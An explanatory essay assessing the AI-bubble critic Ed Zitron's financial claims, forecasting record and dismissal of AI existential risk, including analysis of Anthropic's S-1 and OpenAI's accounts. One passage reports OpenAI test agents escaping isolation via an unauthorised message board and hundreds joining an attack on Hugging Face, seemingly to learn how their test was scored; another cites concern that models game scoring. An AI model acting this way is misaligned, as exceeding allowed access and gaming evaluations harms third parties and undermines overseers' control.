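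In August 2026 Zitron described the industry as increasingly a scheme to funnel money to the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom. He had gone further in June, suggesting that AI labs keep their costs high on purpose to keep the money moving. He offered no evidence about their intentions, and a lab that could serve its customers for less would have an obvious reason to do so. Suppliers have also long lent to their customers or invested in them. This goes wrong when those customers can't find enough paying customers of their own, so the argument still depends on what people will pay for AI.

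For that reason Zitron has become suspicious of the revenue figures themselves. When Jon Bateman, interviewing him for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, mentioned that Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, Zitron called this a myth. He said Anthropic doesn't break down its revenue by type of customer, and that a claim to have 300,000 business subscriptions could mean almost anything. He had a point about disclosure, but the missing figures don't make Bateman's statement false. Zitron makes a similar complaint about Microsoft, which reported AI revenue at a rate of $37 billion a year. He thinks most of it is OpenAI paying for computing, and perhaps $8 billion comes from other customers.

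Zitron told Vanity Fair that without the financial engineering, language models are "probably a $30 billion-a-year industry" (quoted in Heer, 2026, *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*). In June he had put the combined projected revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic for 2026 at about $60 billion, so he must believe that at least half of that revenue won't last. Heer objects that financial experts and more careful journalists have raised the same worries about spending and valuations without the incendiary claims.

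By October Zitron was writing about household savings. In *AI Had Better Work Out*, Zitron (2026) calculated that nine companies tied to AI made up 46.5% of the NASDAQ 100, an index of large companies on the American NASDAQ exchange. He also cited Federal Reserve data showing that shares accounted for 37.9% of American household wealth. A crash would therefore hurt many people who have never used a chatbot. But the nine include Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which had large, profitable businesses before the AI boom, so only part of their value depends on the boom.

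In August Zitron had nearly 115,000 subscribers, and he said that the paid newsletter and podcast were now his business and that he no longer really worked as a publicist. This eases the old worry that he was criticizing the industry that paid him. But it also gives him a financial incentive to keep arguing that AI is a bubble, since he sells the paid edition as a deep look at the bubble's finances. He says he owns no shares and has not bet on share prices falling.

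### AGI and the "religious cult"

Seven months after calling OpenAI's goal noble, Zitron wrote in *The Rot-Com Bubble* that AGI was "totally and utterly impossible" to build with generative AI. He described AGI as AI that "experiences human-like cognition" and linked to a Time article about why language models aren't sentient. But AGI usually means being able to do the work, and his argument doesn't rule out a system that could do it without experiencing anything.

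He also dismisses existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently takes control from it. An episode of *Better Offline* with science writer Adam Becker and computer scientist Cal Newport presented the risk narrative as the work of a "religious cult".

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Coxon said that almost everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic believes there is a decent chance that their systems could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. Zitron (2026) replied within days in *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands*. He complained that Coxon gave few specifics and did not mention harms that had already happened, such as suicides and a murder-suicide linked to ChatGPT, or pollution from the gas turbines that power a data centre. He argued that talk of an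 unstoppable force lets companies avoid responsibility for what he called "poorly-programmed cloud software".

Zitron also ridiculed Coxon's suggestion that an AI could make ten thousand copies of itself, because a large model takes up terabytes of memory. That size would make copying slower and more expensive, but AI companies already run many copies of their models at once. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains its successors without people, "still-theoretical", which is fair for the fully automatic kind. But METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

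The only tangible thing Zitron found in Coxon's warnings was a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Relying on Newport's account, he explained that OpenAI had been testing new models on a set of 869 hacking challenges. This explains why the models were hacking, but not why they broke into another company. METR found that about 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI was supposed to have isolated from each other, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Zitron is right that OpenAI was responsible for its software. But the researchers who worry about AI also say that companies can't reliably control what they have built, and OpenAI failed to control its agents in this case.

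Many of those researchers helped to invent the technology. According to Forbes Australia, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said in Toronto in November that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is closer than expected and that we don't know how to keep it under control. At the same event Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on human feedback, saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the scoring. His argument doesn't require AI to be conscious or mysterious, so pointing out that AI is only software doesn't answer it. Hinton and Christiano could still be wrong about how soon the danger will arrive or how great it is.

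Critics of big technology companies disagree about the fear of AI. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. The Nation, which had published Zitron's attack on Silicon Valley two years earlier, ran it on the day his article appeared. Brian Merchant, a technology and labour journalist, agrees with Zitron that AI will not exterminate humanity. But Merchant thinks the fear may help the movement against the big technology companies, whereas Zitron thinks people are being frightened by something AI can't do.

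## How well have his predictions and methods held up?

By the summer of 2026, several of Zitron's deadlines for the AI industry had passed, and Luu checked the results. He had seen a Reddit post mocking Zitron's record and wondered whether its author had picked out the worst predictions. Luu says he has no particular financial interest in AI companies. He had earlier reviewed predictions by well-known futurists, many of whom expected too much progress, and found them mostly wrong as well.

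### Luu's review

Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without specifying good or bad ones, then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He corrected for what he thought were ChatGPT's misreadings and dropped predictions that were untestable or bound to come true. He judged Zitron "wrong on roughly everything" that was left.

Zitron's clearest miss is the date of the crash. Asked to guess when the bubble would pop, he answered, "No later than Q2 2026", according to the extracts from Luu's list in Tsai (2026), *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions*. That quarter ended in June, and in November he wrote in *Premium: Bursting Bubbles* (2026) that the bubble was "yet to burst".

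He was also wrong about Cursor, an AI coding tool. His *Anthropic Is Bleeding Out* described how Anthropic had raised prices for Cursor, its largest customer for direct access to its models, forcing Cursor to change its business model. He expected a fire sale and, in Luu's paraphrase, thought even $10 billion implausible. Cursor sold in 2026 for $60 billion. Even if the buyer overpaid, as buyers do in bubbles, Zitron's prediction about the sale price was wrong.

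Google had forecast that its Gemini chatbot would have 500 million users by the end of 2025. Zitron called this "a number so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", and named the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Gemini reached 750 million. User numbers are a weak measure of demand, because Google can promote Gemini to people who use its other products. But Zitron had accused Google of pushing AI into everything, so he had good reason to expect a large number.

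In a November 2024 talk, Zitron said of Meta, "it's a dying product, and it's kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue rose from $135 billion in 2023 to $201 billion in 2025, and its operating profit from $47 billion to $83 billion. He had relied on an outside firm's estimate of visits to Facebook, although Meta's own figures showed usage generally rising. The prediction doesn't follow from his idea of the rot economy, since a company can make its products worse and still earn more.

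Luu was most critical of Zitron's confidence. A forecaster who gives events a 70% chance should be wrong three times in ten, but someone who says a chief executive deserves to be fired for making a forecast is claiming to be nearly certain that the forecast is wrong, and should almost never be mistaken.

Luu's review didn't use a random sample of predictions, and ChatGPT may have favoured bold, quotable ones, which are more likely to fail. His tone is hostile, and he thinks his post almost certainly contains several errors. He has already corrected one, after a reader pointed out that a prediction he had linked to GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5. These problems make any percentage score for Zitron based on the review unreliable, but the four results above don't depend on Luu's tone or judgment.

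Luu also defended Zitron on one point. The Reddit post had counted his forecast that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months as false. Luu read the original and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. It raised the money, so the forecast hasn't turned out to be false. Luu left it out of his scoring because a company that spends more than it earns has to do one or the other.

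Zitron's predictions have since become harder to check. Luu found that most of those made after November 2025 were untestable or hadn't yet come due. Zitron wrote that it wasn't "super useful to attach things to time", and that he would rather describe what would make the bubble pop. That could be an improvement if he names conditions others can observe.

### The models kept improving

In the summer of 2024, Zitron wrote that generative AI "is peaking, if it hasn't already peaked", as the journalist Kelsey Piper recalls in *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026). That December, he said generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year". In January 2026, he said models were "basically the same as they were a year ago".

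METR's results contradict Zitron. In November 2026, METR reported that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year. Luu doesn't trust METR's benchmark and prefers to judge by experience, but his experience also contradicts Zitron. With a few minutes of his own time, he had AI build a text-search engine that he thinks would once have cost more than $1 million in programmers' pay.

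Zitron's mistake was partly in his reasoning. Even if nobody can stop language models from hallucinating, programmers can work around the problem, as Luu had noted in 2024. A model writes some code, a computer runs it and reports any errors, and the model tries again until the code passes its tests. Fewer of the model's mistakes then reach the user.

He had also written that AI wasn't "getting much more efficient". Piper says the price of GPT-4's level of ability has fallen to about a thousandth of what it was when GPT-4 came out.

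### The missing days of 2025

People often cite Zitron's calculations. The Miami Herald, for example, reported his calculation that OpenAI's planned computing bill for one year, $50 billion or more, was over half of the world's spending on AI computing.

One of Zitron's best-known calculations was wrong. He estimated Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $3.6 billion, which he thought suspicious. The Information, a technology news site, had reported $4.5 billion. Such estimates usually start from the annualised revenue that a company announces, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Dividing each announced figure by twelve gives the monthly revenue around that time, and adding up the months gives the year's total.

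Luu quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who found that Zitron's spreadsheet left out 1–10 February, counted 1–10 March twice, treated the two months from 21 August to 21 October as one, and skipped the rest of October. Another reader spotted a 30 February. The February and March errors nearly cancel out, but the later ones remove about 40 days from late in the year, when Anthropic was earning most. If its revenue was then running at $6 billion a year, those days would account for nearly $700 million, most of the gap between the two totals. Luu says the numbers work out once the dates are corrected.

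Anthropic's own accounts also suggest that Zitron's total is too low. In October 2026 the company published an S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before first selling shares to the public. Tsai (2026), *Anthropic S-1*, quotes growth rates that CNBC took from an updated version. They imply revenue of about $2.6 billion in the first nine months of 2025. For Zitron's total to be right, revenue would have had to fall from $1.4 billion in the third quarter to about $1 billion in the fourth, which is hard to believe of a company growing so fast.

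### What Anthropic's filing settled

In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and its first operating profit, $559 million. In *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, Zitron (2026) doubted both figures. Anthropic's finance chief had sworn in March that the company had earned more than $5 billion "to date", and Zitron thought this was too little to fit the reported sales. He also pointed out that Anthropic was renting data centres from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, with a discount in May and June. He wrote that he couldn't wait for OpenAI and Anthropic to file their S-1s.

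The filing contradicted Zitron's doubts about revenue, showing that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year. *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026) put the second quarter at $11.6 billion, more than the leaked forecast. The finance chief's statement was true but understated revenue by a wide margin. Zitron had considered that explanation and doubted it.

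His predictions about Anthropic's profit held up better. The company made an operating loss of $693 million over the half-year, although it reported a $1.6 billion profit by its own adjusted measure. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that it returned to an operating loss that quarter. Zitron and the Journal had both warned that the profit might not last. Two months at SpaceX's full price would have cost $2.5 billion, so the discount could easily have been larger than the expected profit.

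But Zitron had also claimed that Anthropic's costs rise in line with its revenue, so that growth doesn't help. In the first half of 2025 the company had revenue of $1.2 billion and an operating loss of $2.1 billion, so it spent about $2.75 for every dollar it took in. A year later it spent about $1.04, so its costs had grown more slowly than its revenue. Even if SpaceX had charged nothing in May and June, paying the full price would have raised the figure only to about $1.20.

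Zitron (2026), in *Exit Liquidity*, responded to the filing two days after the press reported it. He argued that the results described a company that no longer existed, because Anthropic had since taken on more than $430 billion of obligations it couldn't cancel. He accused it of deliberately misleading investors "at a scale unseen in the history of IPOs". That is a serious charge to base on obligations the company had itself disclosed. In its amended filing in November, Anthropic also warned investors to expect rising costs and continuing losses, according to a post reproduced in Marcus (2026), *Just say no to Anthropic's IPO*.

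The next week, promoting *Running Dry* (2026), Zitron put Anthropic's total commitments at $895 billion and predicted a liquidity crisis, in which a company lacks the cash to pay its bills on time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded nearly the opposite. He called Anthropic profitable because its cash flow was positive in the first half, and noted that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. But he too counted about $800 billion of commitments to buy computing.

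They disagree mainly about future growth. If Anthropic had to pay $895 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year. A few more quarters of fast growth would close that gap, but a long slowdown would be disastrous.

There are signs of a slowdown. By Blodget's figures, Anthropic added $6.8 billion of revenue in the second quarter and $5.2 billion in the third, and barely grew from July to September. Zitron also relied on data from Ramp, which handles companies' expenses. Among more than 85,000 American businesses, AI spending by the heaviest spenders peaked in July, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up again, and one quarter of data is too little to settle whether it will.

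### From a bad business to a fraud

Piper thinks the bubble argument is worth making and wishes Zitron made it better. In April 2026 she compared his early articles with his latest. In 2024 he had quoted companies admitting that AI earned them little, and asked whether it would ever improve enough to change that, which Piper considered a reasonable question. The models then improved, and about 30% of Fortune 500 companies signed deals with a leading AI start-up. She argued that Zitron turned to allegations of fraud instead of addressing these new facts.

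He compared OpenAI to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in a fraud. OpenAI had announced revenue of $2 billion a month, and he wrote that he would bet it was counting free usage as sales, though he admitted "I don't have proof". The Information later reported first-quarter revenue of about $5.7 billion, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. That is about $1.9 billion a month, close to what OpenAI had announced, though the figure was unaudited.

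The best figures on OpenAI come from Zitron's own reporting. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* recounts that he obtained the company's audited accounts for 2025, which the Financial Times verified. They show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. He was right that OpenAI was losing enormous sums, but with $13 billion in audited revenue, the company doesn't look much like FTX. The loss also seems to be shrinking relative to sales, from about $1.60 per dollar of revenue in 2025 to $1.22 in early 2026.

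Piper also noticed that Zitron argues both that companies are building far too many data centres and that many of the planned ones aren't getting built. Both may be true, but overbuilding is less dangerous if many of the planned centres aren't built. She overstated her case, however, when she called his turn to allegations of fraud "basically an admission" that he could no longer argue from economics. He did so again two months later, when he published his long calculation of the rent that data centres would have to earn.

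Heer was harsher in *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*, writing that a sceptic asks questions in good faith and builds a view from the answers, whereas Zitron's thinking had become "much closer to conspiracy thinking". Zitron's response to the S-1 gives this some support. He had asked for audited-quality numbers, and when they showed more revenue than the leaked figures he had doubted, he accused the company of deceiving people in another way.

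Heer also complained that the media keep choosing Zitron when "far more qualified, sober, and accurate options" exist. Heer is critical of the industry too, and concluded in *Anthropic's Looney Tunes IPO* (2026) that Anthropic "is not a serious company". But Zitron obtained OpenAI's accounts, which more sober critics did not. He also reported Anthropic's and Cursor's bills from Amazon in *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, using sources with direct knowledge of them. When promoting Bateman and Zitron's *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (2025), the Carnegie Endowment called Zitron's writings on AI finances "must-reads, even for his critics".

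### Early, or wrong?

Many of Zitron's readers say that he is early rather than wrong. Zitron complained in November that people who call a bubble early are told that "being early is the same thing as being wrong". He added that people who promote AI rarely explain who will win, how or when. He has a point, since vague optimism is as hard to test as a prediction of a crash with no date.

The defence that Zitron was early works better for his prediction of a crash than for his claims about the technology. Investors lost fortunes on internet companies in 2000 even though the internet became as important as they had hoped, so better models don't rule out an AI crash. But his claim that models had stopped improving was wrong when he made it, because they went on to improve.

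Recht (2026), in *The Reverent in the Right*, defends critics more generally, arguing that people should judge criticism as a diagnosis, not a forecast. A doctor can be right about a disease without knowing when the patient will die. This defence applies to Zitron's account of why companies make their products worse, but not to his prediction about the second quarter of 2026.

A reader quoted by Tsai made perhaps the best case for Zitron. The reader expects companies that spend heavily on AI coding to switch to cheaper models that anyone can download, leaving OpenAI and Anthropic without enough revenue to meet their commitments. If there is then more data-centre capacity than customers need, insurers and private lenders could lose money too. Unlike Zitron's original argument, this one gets stronger as models improve, because the cheaper models become good enough to replace the expensive ones.

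Some economists and investors share the worry. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, whom Zitron quoted at length in October, wrote that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside technology. Revenue per worker was flat at the 493 S&P 500 companies other than the seven technology giants. That average can hide gains at particular firms and doesn't show what would have happened without AI. Still, AI companies need these customers to keep spending more. The investor Paul Kedrosky pointed out in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (2026) that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from customers who pay by usage, so falling prices could hurt it quickly.

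Zitron has good grounds for rejecting the comparison with Uber. In *Why Are We Still Doing This?*, he put Uber's losses at about $30 billion over roughly a decade. OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 alone was about 70% of that. In *Reality Check*, he also mocked a forecast that OpenAI would take in more than $125 billion in 2029, nearly ten times its 2025 revenue. It is too early to judge that forecast.

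### Can a publicist be an independent critic?

Zitron made most of these predictions while running EZPR, a public relations firm for technology companies. A publicist who also writes about the industry could go easy on clients or attack their competitors. To rule this out, readers would need to compare EZPR's clients over those years with the companies he criticised. The clients named in 2021, such as a drone maker and a news app, didn't compete with OpenAI or Anthropic, but that list is old. The job may also have given him a reason not to criticise AI, since start-ups that used it were possible customers.

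Audiences have not always been told that Zitron works in public relations. Carnegie introduced him in 2025 as an "author, podcaster, publicist", but IT Brew's *'Complete hogwash'* called him the chief executive of "EZ Primary Research", a name that doesn't suggest public relations.

Now that he has largely left publicity, his newsletter income matters more. A subscription costs $70 a year, and he opened his response to Anthropic's filing by advertising a sale. Michał Zalewski, whom Luu quotes, thinks that commentators can also get trapped by their audiences. Provocative opinions win attention, the attention encourages stronger opinions, and eventually the opinion becomes a personal brand that the commentator can't easily change.

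This incentive doesn't make his figures wrong, and others can check them without knowing who pays him. Lee found the missing days by looking at the spreadsheet, and the Financial Times verified the OpenAI accounts.
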